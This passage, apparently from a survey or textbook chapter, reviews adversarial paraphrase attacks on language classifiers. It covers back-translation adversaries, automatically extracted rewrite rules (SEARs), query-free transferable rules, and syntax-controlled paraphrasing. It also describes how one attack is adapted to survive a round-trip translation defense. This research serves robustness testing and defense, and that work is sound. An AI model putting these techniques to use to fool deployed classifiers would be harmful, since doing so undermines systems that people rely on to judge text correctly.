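The automatic method did about as well as the workers, with 108 successes to 101 on pictures and 78 to 76 on reviews. When workers chose from the top five, the totals rose to 135 and 99. These numbers are less certain than 300 comparisons would suggest, because each task had only 100 original sentences. The automatic method had one best adversary for each sentence, so its 108 successes on pictures are probably 36 adversaries counted three times.

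The improvement from 108 to 135 shows that the scorer often ranked a faulty rewrite above a good one that people could easily spot. The study does not show how often an automatic adversary keeps the meaning, because the failures include sentences for which the method found no adversary. Its ratings therefore cannot be compared directly with those of TextFooler's examples. The raters were also asked to judge similarity, which is the question Morris and colleagues object to.

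Ribeiro and colleagues name two faults in the scorer: it penalizes changed prepositions too little and favours common words. The second follows from the formula that Ormazabal and colleagues later derived. If P(x′|x) is P(x′) × M(x, x′), then the ratio inside the score is

[P(x′) / P(x)] × [M(x, x′) / M(x, x)]

The first factor raises a paraphrase's score simply because it is a more common sentence than the original. Mallinson and colleagues had used a different correction, which compares P(x′|x) with P(x′|x′), the probability that translating the paraphrase out and back returns it unchanged. Both probabilities contain the factor P(x′), so it cancels. But that factor also helps exclude unnatural sentences, which is one reason Ribeiro and colleagues chose a translation-based score. *NMTScore* (2022) examined round-trip probabilities as a general measure of similarity between texts, including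 texts in different languages.

People and the automatic method also found different rewrites. In roughly a third of the comparisons between them, only one succeeded. The workers changed more of the text. Their rewrites differed from the original by an average of 18.1 character edits for questions about pictures and 43.3 for reviews, compared with 6.2 and 9.0 for SEAs. The automatic method changed "Where are the men?" to "Where are the males?" and "What kind of meat" to "What sort of meat", which a good word substitution attack might also have found. A worker changed "Also great directing and photography" to "Photography and directing were on point". Workers could also use details from the picture. One expanded "How many suitcases?" to ask how many were sitting on the shelf.

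Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this difference to the translation models, which tend to keep a sentence's structure. The models were also inaccurate on long texts, so the attack works only on single sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues then extracted general rewrite rules from SEAs. Researchers who paraphrase sentences into a chosen structure use back-translation as a baseline.

### Two pivot languages and a digital assistant

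The pivot language affects which paraphrases come back. In *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues (2019) tested this on a model that interprets requests about alarms and the weather. The model must identify the user's intent, such as cancelling an alarm, and mark the details, such as a time or place. An answer counts as correct only if the intent and every detail are right.

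They translated about 7,000 test requests into Czech or Spanish and back, kept the five most probable results for each, and removed any that matched the original. They then sampled only from paraphrases that changed the predicted intent. Two people labelled each sampled paraphrase from scratch, a third settled disagreements, and the annotators discarded meaningless or ambiguous requests. Labelling from scratch was necessary because a plausible paraphrase can change the correct answer. For example, "Pause the alarm" may pass for a paraphrase of "Cancel the alarm", but it is a different command.

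The model's accuracy was 87.1% on the original requests. On the sets back-translated with Facebook's system, it was 21.4% with Spanish as the pivot and 34.2% with Czech. On a second Czech set, made with a publicly available system, it was 28.4%. The sets contain only paraphrases that changed the model's answer, so these figures do not show that it got most paraphrases wrong.

They do suggest how often back-translation changed the correct label, however. If the model got one of these requests right, the intent it predicted was correct and differed from the one it had predicted before paraphrasing. Einolghozati and colleagues report that paraphrasing rarely corrected an earlier mistake, so in most such cases the paraphrase must have changed what the user was asking for. That applies to roughly a fifth of the Spanish set and a third of the Czech set behind the larger figure, even after people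 had removed nonsensical paraphrases. The true shares may be higher, because a request with the right intent but a wrong detail counts as an error.

Translating through Spanish more often added articles and "-ing" forms, as in "pausing my current alarm". Translating through Czech, which is less closely related to English, varied the verbs more and turned the same request into "suspend my current alarm". Back-translation also made some structural changes, often turning commands into statements.

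Adding back-translated requests to the training data helped most when training and testing used the same pivot language. Each added request kept the intent of the original, and the existing model labelled its details.

| Training data | Original requests | Spanish set | Czech set (Facebook's system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 87.1% | 21.4% | 34.2% |
| With Spanish paraphrases | 86.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
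| With Czech paraphrases | 86.8% | 32.0% | 50.7% |

The same method works with other languages, and *destroR* uses English as the pivot to attack models for Bangla.

### What goes wrong on the way

Sometimes the sentence comes back unchanged, which makes it useless as an attack. This happens because the original wording is usually a very good translation of its own translation. Einolghozati and colleagues delete such results, while Mallinson and colleagues rerank the candidates to favour those that differ from the original.

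Other sentences change too much. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples from NLLB, an openly available translation model, with Chinese as the pivot language. The company name "tenaska" came back as "Fish". A list of course descriptions at the "jones graduate school" became a list of courses "at SUS", losing both the name and the word "descriptions". A film review's remark that the picture runs only 84 minutes "but it's no glance" came back ending in "it is not a one-shot".

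Smaller losses are harder to notice. In one of Mallinson and colleagues' examples, a president who "seemed opposed" to an idea "opposed" it after the round trip. In another, "60% of the land is desert" became "60% of the desert is desert". In "Beauty is not in the eye of the beholder", the last phrase became "the mind of the viewer", which is understandable but no longer the proverb. A sentiment classifier should give the same answer in all three cases, but a model that checks facts or inferences might be right to change its answer in the first two.

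Despite these examples, the paraphrases ranked well overall. Mallinson and colleagues asked workers to rank their system's output, the output of an older translation method and a human paraphrase by meaning and fluency. With 1 as the best rank, the system averaged 1.83, the human paraphrases 2.00 and the older method 2.26. The human paraphrases came from noisy collections, which helps explain why the system beat them overall. On two translations of a Jules Verne novel, the human versions ranked higher, averaging 1.81 to the system's 1.94.

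Ormazabal and colleagues try to avoid losing detail by not producing a pivot sentence. They train a system to turn an English sentence into an internal representation from which its French translation is easy to predict but the English wording is hard to reconstruct. A decoder then generates a new English sentence from that representation. Because the representation must account for all the likely translations, a single ambiguous one is less likely to make two different sentences look the same. A setting controls how much of the original wording the system removes, and therefore how much it favours variety over keeping the meaning.

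### Back-translation with current models

Newer language models translate much better than the systems behind SEAs. Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, use a compressed version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to rewrite test data for models that turn texts into vectors. In back-translation, Gemma translates each text into a randomly chosen language and back. Three people rated 100 English examples from 1 to 5. The average was 4.10 for making the intended change while keeping the meaning, and 4.40 for fluency. When Gemma paraphrased directly, without translating, the averages were 4.07 and 4.04.

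On this evidence, back-translation keeps the meaning about as well as direct paraphrasing and reads more fluently. But 5.51% of the back-translations were identical to the input, compared with 0.75% across all eight kinds of rewriting that Frank and Afli tested. An unchanged sentence loses no meaning, so these outputs may have raised the average. Back-translation also did worse on texts originally in Spanish, averaging 3.63 for quality, while direct paraphrasing averaged 4.10.

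The 4.10 is higher than the 3.28 that Morris and colleagues found for TextFooler, but the comparison is biased towards back-translation. TextFooler's texts had all fooled a model, while Frank and Afli sampled their rewrites regardless of any model's answer. An attack keeps only the paraphrases that change the answer, and the dialogue study suggests that many of those also change the meaning.

The choice of pivot language still matters with current models. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) translated 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back. Another language model compared each result with the original and deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as a complete loss of meaning. The usual pass mark is 80.

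On three chains of languages with plenty of training data, 97.0% of Gemini 3 Flash's results passed, and 72.7% of Gemma 3's. On the two chains that included languages such as Amharic, Quechua and Guarani, the figures fell to 59.2% for Gemini and 1.0% for Gemma. Five translations in a row are a much harsher test than the usual two, but a tester who picks pivot languages at random risks the same kinds of error.

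Pass rates also varied with the type of text. Averaged over all the models tested, 61.5% of passages testing basic sentence meaning passed, but only 30.8% of informal passages did. Idioms and cultural metaphors, which Skorobogat and colleagues tested separately, passed 35.3% of the time. Film and restaurant reviews, the usual material for attacks on sentiment classifiers, are often informal and full of idioms.

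### Sending word substitutions through a round trip

Back-translation can also make adversarial examples ineffective. Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, took examples that had fooled BERT on short film reviews, translated them into Spanish, German and French and back, and had BERT classify the results. The examples came from six attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS and BAE, and some of the attacks changed characters instead of whole words. On average, over 66% of the examples no longer fooled BERT after a round trip through at least one of the three languages. With a single language, about half of TextFooler's examples still fooled it.

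TextFooler's examples were the least likely to survive back-translation, and BAE's were the most likely. A plausible reason is that translation replaces TextFooler's rare words with more common ones. For example, TextFooler changed "Exceptionally well acted" to "Exceptionally opportune acted", which BERT classified as negative. Back-translation turned this into "exceptionally timely performed", which BERT classified as positive again.

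BAE's better survival rate may be partly due to how often its substitutions change the correct label. If a substitution turns praise into criticism, an accurate translation will keep the criticism, and the classifier's new answer will still be correct. An attack can therefore survive a round trip without having kept the original meaning.

Bhandari and Chen say that round-trip translation defends effectively against existing attacks and takes little compute. But a system that used it would also have to translate ordinary inputs, and SEAs show that back-translating an input can turn a model's correct answer into an error.

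An attacker can also adapt by adding a translation step to an existing attack, as in Bhandari and Chen's NMT-Text-Attack. The attack ranks the words and proposes replacements as usual. It then translates each altered text through the chosen languages and back, and queries the victim model with the results. It discards any result that no longer gets the wrong label, applies its usual filters to the rest, and keeps the remaining text most similar to the original.

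Every example found this way survives translation through the chosen languages, but the success rate fell by about 30% on average compared with the original attacks. TextFooler kept 70.7% of its successes on short film reviews and 60.0% on Yelp reviews. Allowing more than 40 candidate replacements per word recovered some of the loss. The examples were also more likely to survive translation through a language that the attack had not used. When the attack checked only two of the three languages, 67% to 74% of TextFooler's examples survived the third, compared with about 51% without the check.

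The surviving examples usually contain more changes. On Yelp reviews, the share of words that TextFooler altered rose from 41.4% to 56.3%, and its average sentence similarity fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Bhandari and Chen nevertheless conclude that the method preserves the quality of the original attacks. They base this on automatic scores, some of which are identical for the two datasets, possibly because of a copying error.

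Their printed examples are mixed. In a review of a bad haircut, plain PWWS changed "an awful experience" to "an awesome experience", and round-trip translation turned "awesome" into "amazing". With the translation check, PWWS used "direful" instead, which the round trip turned into "terrible".

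## Rewrite rules extracted automatically from paraphrases

Back-translation yields adversarial examples one at a time. A developer with thousands of them may not have time to read them all and may not notice what they have in common. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore turn these examples into search-and-replace rules, which they call semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs). One rule can cause errors on many sentences, and a person can accept or reject it with one decision.

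### From one rewrite to a rule

A rule (a→c) replaces the first occurrence of the pattern a in a sentence with c. For example, (movie→film) turns "Great movie!" into "Great film!". The method starts from an adversary, which is a paraphrase that changes the victim model's answer, such as "Which color is it?" for "What color is it?". It then proposes several rules that would produce the same rewrite.

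The simplest rule comes from the shortest continuous stretch of words that differs between a question and its paraphrase, such as (What→Which). This rule applies to every question containing "What", including many that it would spoil. The method therefore also generates rules that include the word before or after the change, such as (What color→Which color), which is safer but covers only questions about colour.

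To get rules between these extremes, the method replaces some words with part-of-speech tags. NOUN matches any noun, and WP matches a pronoun such as "what" or "who". Applied to the example, this also produces (What NOUN→Which NOUN), (WP color→Which color) and (WP NOUN→Which NOUN). A tag can appear on the right of a rule only if it also appears on the left, so that the rule can copy the word it matched. For example, (What NOUN→Which NOUN) rewrites "What kind of floor is it?" as "Which kind of floor is it?".

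A filter then keeps a rule only if at least 90% of the sentences it rewrites count as equivalent in meaning to the originals. It removes (What→Which) because that rule also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". Requiring a noun after "What" excludes such questions.

The filter uses the similarity score from back-translation, with its crowdsourced threshold, so it has the same faults as that score. No person judges each rewrite individually.

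### Choosing a short list

Many of the surviving rules overlap, and a developer will look at only a limited number, B. The method looks for the set R of at most B rules that maximizes

Σ over x of [ max over r in R of S(x, r(x)) × SEA(x, r(x)) ]

x runs over the sentences the victim handled correctly, and r(x) is the sentence after applying rule r. S is the similarity score. SEA is 1 if the rewrite counts as equivalent and changes the victim's answer, and 0 otherwise. Because of the inner maximum, each sentence counts only once, at the score of the highest-scoring rule that produces such a rewrite.

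Suppose there are five questions and three candidate rules, and at most two of the rules can be selected. All the rewrites in this table fooled the model Ribeiro and colleagues tested, but the scores are invented. ADV matches an adverb, including "where" and "how".

| Question | What NOUN→Which NOUN | What color→Which color | ADV is→ADV's |
|---|---|---|---|
| What color is the tray? | 0.8 | 0.8 | – |
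| What color is the jet? | 0.8 | 0.8 | – |
| What kind of floor is it? | 0.9 | – | – |
| Where is the jet? | – | – | 0.7 |
| How is the desk? | – | – | 0.6 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

A greedy algorithm first takes the rule with the highest total, (What NOUN→Which NOUN), and then takes whichever rule adds most to that total. The rule (What color→Which color) has the second-highest total but adds nothing, because the first rule already breaks the same two questions with the same rewrites. The contraction rule adds 1.3, bringing the total to 3.8, the highest possible for any two of these rules.

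Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. But adding a rule never lowers the total, and a given rule adds the same or less as the set grows. For objectives with these two properties, the greedy algorithm always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. It can fall short of the best when, for example, it must choose two rules and one rule breaks questions 1 to 4, another breaks 1, 2 and 5, and a third breaks 3, 4 and 6, all with a score of 1. The greedy algorithm takes the first rule and ends with a total of 5, while the other two together would reach 6.

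### The rules and the errors they cause

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the method on three models that predate large language models. One answers questions about a passage, one answers questions about pictures, and one classifies film reviews. The flip rate is the share of all originally correct predictions that a rule turns into errors. VERB matches any verb, VBZ a present-tense verb such as "is", VBD a past-tense verb, and DET a word such as "the".

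| Task | Rule | Example after the rewrite | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | ?→?? | How long is the Rhine?? | 3% |
| Passages | What VBZ→What's | What's the NASUWT? | 2% |
| Passages | What VERB→So what VERB | So what is a new trend in teaching? | 2% |
| Passages | What VBD→And what VBD | And what did Tesla develop in 1887? | 2% |
| Passages | What NOUN→Which NOUN | Which health problem did Tesla have in 1879? | 1% |
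| Pictures | What NOUN→Which NOUN | Which color is the jet? | 3.9% |
| Pictures | WP VBZ→WP's | Who's holding the baby? | 3.3% |
| Pictures | color→colour | What colour is the tray? | 2.2% |
| Pictures | ADV is→ADV's | Where's the jet? | 2.1% |
| Reviews | is→was | Ray Charles was legendary. | 4% |
| Reviews | movie→film | Yeah, the film pretty much sucked. | 2% |
| Reviews | film→movie | Excellent movie. | 1% |
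| Reviews | this→that | Now that is a movie I really dislike. | 1% |
| Reviews | DET NOUN is→it is | It is terrible. | 1% |

In one of these errors, adding a second question mark to a question about the length of the Rhine changed the passage model's answer from 1,230 km to "more than 1,050,000", which is the population of Cologne.

The four rules for questions about pictures together flip more than 10% of the correct predictions, and the training data probably explains why two of them work. The training questions all begin with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how", so the model had never seen one beginning with "which". Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the errors with "colour" to American spelling in the data.

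A rule may have a low flip rate because it rarely fools the model or simply because it rarely applies. Nie (2019), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a reading-group review of the paper, points out that if only 2.2% of the questions contain "color", then the spelling rule fools the model on every one of them.

### Experts with and without the rules

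To see whether people could find such rules themselves, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students, graduates and professors who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. Each participant did one task with pictures and one with reviews. In both, they edited examples, watched the model's predictions and wrote search-and-replace rules. The interface immediately showed how many mistakes a rule caused and which sentences it changed. Participants had about 15 minutes per task to find up to ten rules that caused as many mistakes as possible without changing the meaning of the sentences.

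Each participant then reviewed 20 SEARs per task, one at a time, and accepted only those that kept the meaning. After each rejection, the program recomputed the rest of the list. Only the first ten accepted rules counted towards the comparison.

| | Pictures | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions flipped by experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Predictions flipped by the SEARs they accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
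| Predictions flipped by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent reviewing SEARs | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| SEARs accepted, out of 20 | 8.69 | 17.32 |

The accepted SEARs caused three to five times as many mistakes as the experts' own rules, and took the experts less time. They spent less time on the rules for reviews, which are easier to judge because they contain fewer part-of-speech tags. The experts also had difficulty using these tags in their own rules, and only 50% of them tried any for pictures and 36% for reviews. Nie remarks that linguistics students would have been the right experts. Adding the experts' rules to the SEARs still flipped another 1.5 or 1.6 percentage points of predictions, about half of what the experts' rules flipped alone.

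Every rule the experts saw had passed the automatic filter's 90% test, yet they rejected more than half of the rules for questions about pictures. The two standards differ, since an expert may reject a rule over a few bad cases, but some of the rejected rules are plainly faulty. One changes "are" to "is" and produces "Where is the water bottles". Another deletes "on" after a verb, so that "What are the planes parked on?" becomes "What are the planes parked?". A third replaces "on" with "in", an example of the scorer rating preposition changes too highly.

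Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the faulty rules to errors by the scorer. The gap between picture questions and reviews is probably also due to the difference between the tasks, since many changes that would alter the answer to a question don't change a review's sentiment label.

### Retraining on the rules

A simple way to repair the model is to apply the rules to its training data and retrain it. Ribeiro and colleagues used the rules that at least 20 of the 26 experts had accepted, four for pictures and 16 for reviews. They applied these to the training examples, added the rewritten versions with their original labels, and retrained. They then applied the same rules to validation examples that the model had answered correctly and counted the errors.

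| | Error on rewritten examples | Error on ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures, original model | 12.6% | 44.4% |
| Pictures, retrained | 1.4% | 45.7% |
| Reviews, original model | 12.6% | 22.1% |
| Reviews, retrained | 3.4% | 21.3% |

The changes on ordinary examples are no larger than those from retraining with a different random seed, so the repair did little harm there. Because the test used the same rules as the training, it shows only that the models learned to ignore these particular rewrites, not that they became robust to paraphrase in general. The dialogue system of Einolghozati and colleagues likewise improved most on paraphrases made with the pivot language used in training.

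These figures also help answer Nie's question about how often a rule works where it applies. The flip rates of the four picture rules add up to only 11.5%, so the 12.6% can hardly be a share of all correct predictions and is probably a share of the rewritten questions. If so, the rules flipped the model's answer to about one in eight of the questions they changed, and a rule that always worked would be an exception.

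### Whether "is" and "was" are equivalent

At least 20 experts accepted the rules (is→was) and (this→that) as preserving meaning, although both change the literal meaning. "Ray Charles was legendary" may imply that he is dead or that his reputation has faded. The sentence is still praise, so a model that switches its prediction to "negative" has made a mistake. The rule preserves the label, which seems to be the standard the experts used.

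On other tasks, the same rule can change the correct answer. For example, "Who is the president?" and "Who was the president?" are different questions. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 rules from earlier work about how a model's output should respond to a change in its input. Two of them cover a change of tense, which should leave the answer the same in sentiment analysis but change it in question answering.

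The rule (this→that) changes the meaning less. "Now that is a movie I really dislike" is as hostile as the original. In "The camera really likes her in this movie", "that" could refer to a different film if the reviewer had just mentioned one, but the experiment used single-sentence reviews, where the difference could not matter. The rule (DET NOUN is→it is) loses more information. It turns "The dialog is atrocious" into "It is atrocious", which keeps the sentiment but omits what was atrocious.

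By contrast, the four picture rules that most experts accepted involve contractions, a spelling change and a switch from "what" to "which" before a noun. These rules nearly preserve meaning in the strict sense. They also change very little, and (color→colour) and (movie→film) are single-word replacements. The main advantage of such rules over ordinary word substitution is that a person can reject a bad rule before it produces hundreds of bad examples.

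### Rules that need no queries

Once attackers have found a rule, they can use it against a model they have never queried. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, adapted the idea from SEARs for this purpose. From 63 classifiers, they chose the six whose adversarial examples, taken together, best fooled the others. They tried WordNet synonyms for the words in the training texts and averaged how far each replacement moved the six models' scores away from the correct label. The attack applies the most damaging replacements first and changes at most 30% of the words.

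On short film reviews, these rules succeeded 87.7% of the time across all 63 models, without any queries. PWWS, the WordNet attack, succeeded 92.0% of the time but needed about 98 queries per review. The gap was wider against BERT, where the rules succeeded 58.3% of the time and PWWS 78.5%.

Yuan and colleagues also built rules from word counts alone, choosing replacements that occur more often with the wrong label in the training data. These rules still succeeded on 79.0% of the reviews. Much of the weakness therefore comes from accidental patterns in the data, such as "flaws" appearing in positive reviews and "flaw" in negative ones.

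The rules preserve meaning less well than SEARs. Some rules for positive reviews replace "average" with "mediocre" and "brilliant" with "brainy". In news reports, the rules changed the company name "Nortel Networks" to "Nortel Web" and "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush". Yuan and colleagues call the rules semantics-preserving, but their algorithm relies on WordNet to preserve meaning and has no step like the 90% filter.

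### Rules written by hand

Before SEARs, researchers wrote their rules by hand. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang used such rules to add distracting sentences to passages in a reading comprehension test. Each sentence was specific to one passage and could not be reused on others. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, Jia and Liang recognized the need for rewrites that preserve meaning but did not pursue them because automatic paraphrasing was too difficult.

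Adding a sentence, unlike paraphrasing, is designed to preserve the correct answer but not the meaning of the whole text. The original passage and question stay intact, so the answer remains correct as long as the new sentence neither answers the question nor contradicts the passage. The meaning changes because the text now contains an extra claim.

CheckList, a later framework, organizes hand-written tests by what the tester expects to happen. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) describes its three types of test. Minimum functionality tests are simple cases that target one ability, such as handling negation. Invariance tests, like SEARs, change an input in a way that should not change the output. Directional tests change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For instance, adding "I hated it" to a review should not make the predicted sentiment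 more positive.

A hand-written rule is only as sound as its author's reasoning, but the author knows what it is meant to preserve and can choose rules to suit the task. SEARs come with a statistical estimate of how often they preserve meaning, but it relies on an imperfect score, and the SEARs paper still recommends a human check. The larger difference is in coverage, because testers write rules only for the weaknesses they can imagine, and the expert study suggests that they miss most weaknesses. *AutoTestForge* (2025) adds that CheckList's templates are complicated to design and do not easily capture how different language abilities interact.

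### Fixed rules and large language models

Several recent tests apply hand-written rules to large language models instead of rerunning SEARs to search for each model's own weak points. Their failure rates therefore don't show how these models would fare against rules tailored to them.

Cho and colleagues ran more than 560,000 tests of 36 rules from their catalogue on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, across four tasks. They made the simple edits in code and used Hermes 2 for the more complex ones. On average, 18% of the tests failed because the outputs did not relate to each other as the rule required. GPT-4 failed 14%. These averages include tests of rules that add typing errors and rules that should change the answer, such as adding a negation.

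Among the rules that should not change the answer, switching between active and passive voice failed 15% of the time and back-translation failed 16%. Changing the tense failed 10% of the time, but so did resending the input unchanged. The mix of tasks varies between rules, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but part of the failure rate clearly comes from randomness in the models or from how the test compares answers. When Cho and colleagues reran the failed tests, only 28% failed in all ten runs.

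They also checked 967 failures by hand and judged 62% to be real errors. The most common cause of false alarms was a rewrite that changed the text too much or too little. One rule meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile.

Grammar rules from English dialects produce more natural rewordings because real speakers use them. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, applied these rules one at a time to multiple-choice questions given to GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B. They measured accuracy only on questions that a rule could change, which avoids the problem Nie found with flip rates.

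| Rule | Example after the rewrite | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| "There" becomes "it" | How many kcal is it in one gram of ethanol? | −3.11 |
| "You" becomes "y'all" | can y'all drive with a beer in texas | −1.26 |
| "Is" or "are" disappears before a noun phrase | Alpha emission a type of what? | −0.96 |

These drops in accuracy look small beside the SEAR results, partly because newly correct answers offset new errors. Combining rules has a larger effect. When all the rules for African American English were applied to MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4o-mini got wrong 7.7% of the questions it had answered correctly in standard English. Speakers of that dialect had helped validate the software that makes the changes, which supports the rewrites better than a similarity score would. Still, a reader unfamiliar with a dialect may not take "is it a difference" to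 mean "is there a difference".

*Trans-EnV* (2025) uses language models to make such changes to six sets of test questions, usually about two per question. Three human annotators evaluated the results, and all but one of the rewriting models produced valid text more than 90% of the time.

A model's answer may also change because the question is ambiguous. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rewording rules to find ambiguous questions, on the theory that small changes in wording push a model from one reasonable reading to another. The rules include contractions and a swap between "what" and "which". In questions such as "What color was it", they allow no other change to the question word, much like the restriction that SEARs found automatically.

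They tested the rules on versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma with up to 27 billion parameters and scored each question by how much its answers varied. An ambiguous question scored higher than an unambiguous one about 62% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Disagreement between answers is therefore weak evidence of ambiguity, and many unambiguous questions produced unstable answers. In one set of picture questions, 22 of the 46 false alarms involved counting.

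Chen and colleagues also applied the same rules with a language model instead of fixed templates. Detection got worse in all four settings they compared, falling from 0.755 to 0.715 on one set of picture questions, where 0.5 is chance. They argue that a model must interpret a question to rewrite it, and may settle on one reading. A template cannot interpret the question, so it is more likely to preserve any ambiguity.

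## Paraphrases with a chosen sentence structure

Rewrite rules change a few words at a time, and back-translation usually keeps the structure of the original sentence, so neither shows much about how a model handles the same statement in a different grammatical form. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) let the tester choose that form. Their syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN) takes a sentence and a description of a structure, and generates a paraphrase meant to keep the sentence's meaning and follow that structure.

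### Training data without annotators

To learn this, a network needs pairs of sentences that mean the same but differ in structure, with the structure labelled. Iyyer and colleagues took the pairs from ParaNMT-50M, a collection of more than 50 million pairs made by back-translation. Each pair consists of an original English sentence and a machine translation of its Czech version into English.

A parser supplied the labels. It divides a sentence into nested phrases, so "She drove home." becomes a sentence (S) containing a noun phrase (NP), a verb phrase (VP) and a full stop. The verb phrase in turn contains a verb and another noun phrase. Without the words, the whole parse is

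(S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.))

With so many sentences to parse, Iyyer and colleagues used a faster but less accurate version of the parser, so some of the labels are wrong.

In training, SCPN receives the first sentence of a pair and the parse of the second, and learns to produce the second. In one pair shown in lecture slides from UMass Amherst, the input is "isn't that more a topic for your priest?" and the target is "are you sure that's not a topic for you to discuss with your priest?". These questions differ slightly in meaning, so SCPN learned partly from loose paraphrases.

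### From a template to a sentence

A full parse can contain hundreds of symbols, too many for a user to supply. SCPN therefore accepts a parse template, which is the top two levels of the tree. For "She drove home." the template is S → NP VP followed by a full stop.

When Iyyer and colleagues fed templates straight into SCPN, it often lost the original meaning and produced short, formulaic sentences. SCPN seemed to depend on the full parse for the length of the output and the order of its clauses. They therefore trained a second network, the parse generator, which takes the template and the parse of the original sentence and produces a full parse for SCPN to follow.

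SCPN then produces the paraphrase one word at a time. Its decoder, the part that writes the output, is an LSTM, a type of network that carries a running state from one step to the next. At step t the state is

h(t) = LSTM([w(t−1); a(t); z(t)])

Here w(t−1) is the previous word. The vector a(t) is an average over the words of the original sentence, weighted most toward those relevant to the next word. An ordinary paraphrasing network has only these two inputs. SCPN adds z(t), a similar average over the symbols of the target parse. The weights change at every step, so the network can use one part of the parse for the start of the sentence and another part later. It can also copy words from the original.

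Iyyer and colleagues used the 20 most frequent templates in ParaNMT-50M for every sentence and removed bad paraphrases with two filters. A paraphrase had to have an n-gram overlap (shared words or runs of words) of at least 0.5 with the original and a similarity score of at least 0.7.

The similarity score comes from averaging vectors for words and short strings of letters, so it depends little on word order. This is a weakness in a system built to reorder sentences. "The dog chased the man" and "The man chased the dog" contain the same words and have nearly the same average, so the filters would probably accept one as a paraphrase of the other.

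### One sentence, three templates

One of the paper's test sentences is "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes". The template S → SBAR , NP VP consists of a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and the original has the material for all of these. The parse generator fills in the lower levels of the parse, such as a place for "when" and the clause after it. SCPN produces "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief". This is a good result, but it changes "seem to be" into a prediction.

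The template S → NP IN NP NP VP consists of a noun phrase, a preposition, two more noun phrases and a verb phrase. It has no obvious place for a main clause with a time clause attached. SCPN's output, "look at the time the thief comes", is grammatical but means something different from the original sentence.

A third template is for questions that begin with a verb such as "can", and the result is "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?". Iyyer and colleagues mark only the sentence about looking at the time as a failure. But the question isn't a paraphrase either, since the speaker is asking for a burglar instead of praising one.

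Templates can also lose information in less obvious ways. In another example, a character named Grishanov thinks that Zacharias did not deserve to die, and is aware of the irony of his own situation. A parsing error produced a template with no place for "grishanov thought", so in SCPN's version it is a fact that Zacharias did not deserve to die, and he seems to be the one aware of the irony.

### How often the paraphrases work

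Iyyer and colleagues had three workers rate each of 100 filtered paraphrases from each system, all with a different top-level structure from the original.

| System | Grammatical paraphrase | Ungrammatical paraphrase | Not a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN with full parses | 63.7% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| SCPN with templates | 62.3% | 19.3% | 18.3% |
| Back-translation through Czech | 65.0% | 17.3% | 17.7% |

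Choosing the structure therefore seemed to lower quality only slightly. To test whether SCPN also produced the requested structure, Iyyer and colleagues parsed its output and checked whether the top two levels matched the target exactly. The match rate was 64.5% with gold parses, taken from real paraphrases, and 51.6% with parses from the generator. The generator matched its template 99.9% of the time, so the errors arose when SCPN turned the parse into words. They suspect that odd details in the lower levels of the generated parses led SCPN to make mistakes, and add that many of the mismatches differ from the target by a single phrase.

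Back-translation matched the target structure only 11.1% of the time, and 28.7% of its output kept the structure of the input. Making the translation system's output more varied did not solve this, because workers then rated 49% of the results as not paraphrases.

However, the quality ratings overstate how well SCPN works as an attack. The structures in that test appear to come from existing paraphrases of the same sentences, so they were known to be possible. An attack applies a fixed list of structures to every sentence. *Neural Syntactic Preordering for Controlled Paraphrase Generation* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020) tested SCPN that way, with ten templates for each sentence. A similarity filter rejected 40.6% of the outputs. People judged 39.3% of the rest not to be paraphrases, about twice the share in the original test. In one case, SCPN turned "I was the first grower to use hydroponics"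 into "where did i have the first tendency to use hydroponics?".

Goyal and Durrett's alternative finds rearrangements that suit each sentence. It replaces two phrases with labels, leaving a skeleton such as "If S I will VP", which a network rewrites as "I will VP if S". The method repeats this inside the phrases, then gives the resulting word order to a paraphrasing network as guidance it may partly ignore. The filter rejected only 15.9% of the results. People still judged 32.9% of the rest not to be paraphrases, compared with 34.3% for a similar network with no control over structure. Poorly fitting templates therefore explain some of SCPN's failures, while the others come from the difficulty of paraphrasing itself.

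### The attack on two classifiers

Iyyer and colleagues attacked an LSTM classifier on sentiment analysis and natural language inference. For sentiment analysis they used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains sentences from film reviews, many of them long and complicated. For inference they used SICK, which contains pairs of short, simple sentences, and they paraphrased only the first sentence of each pair.

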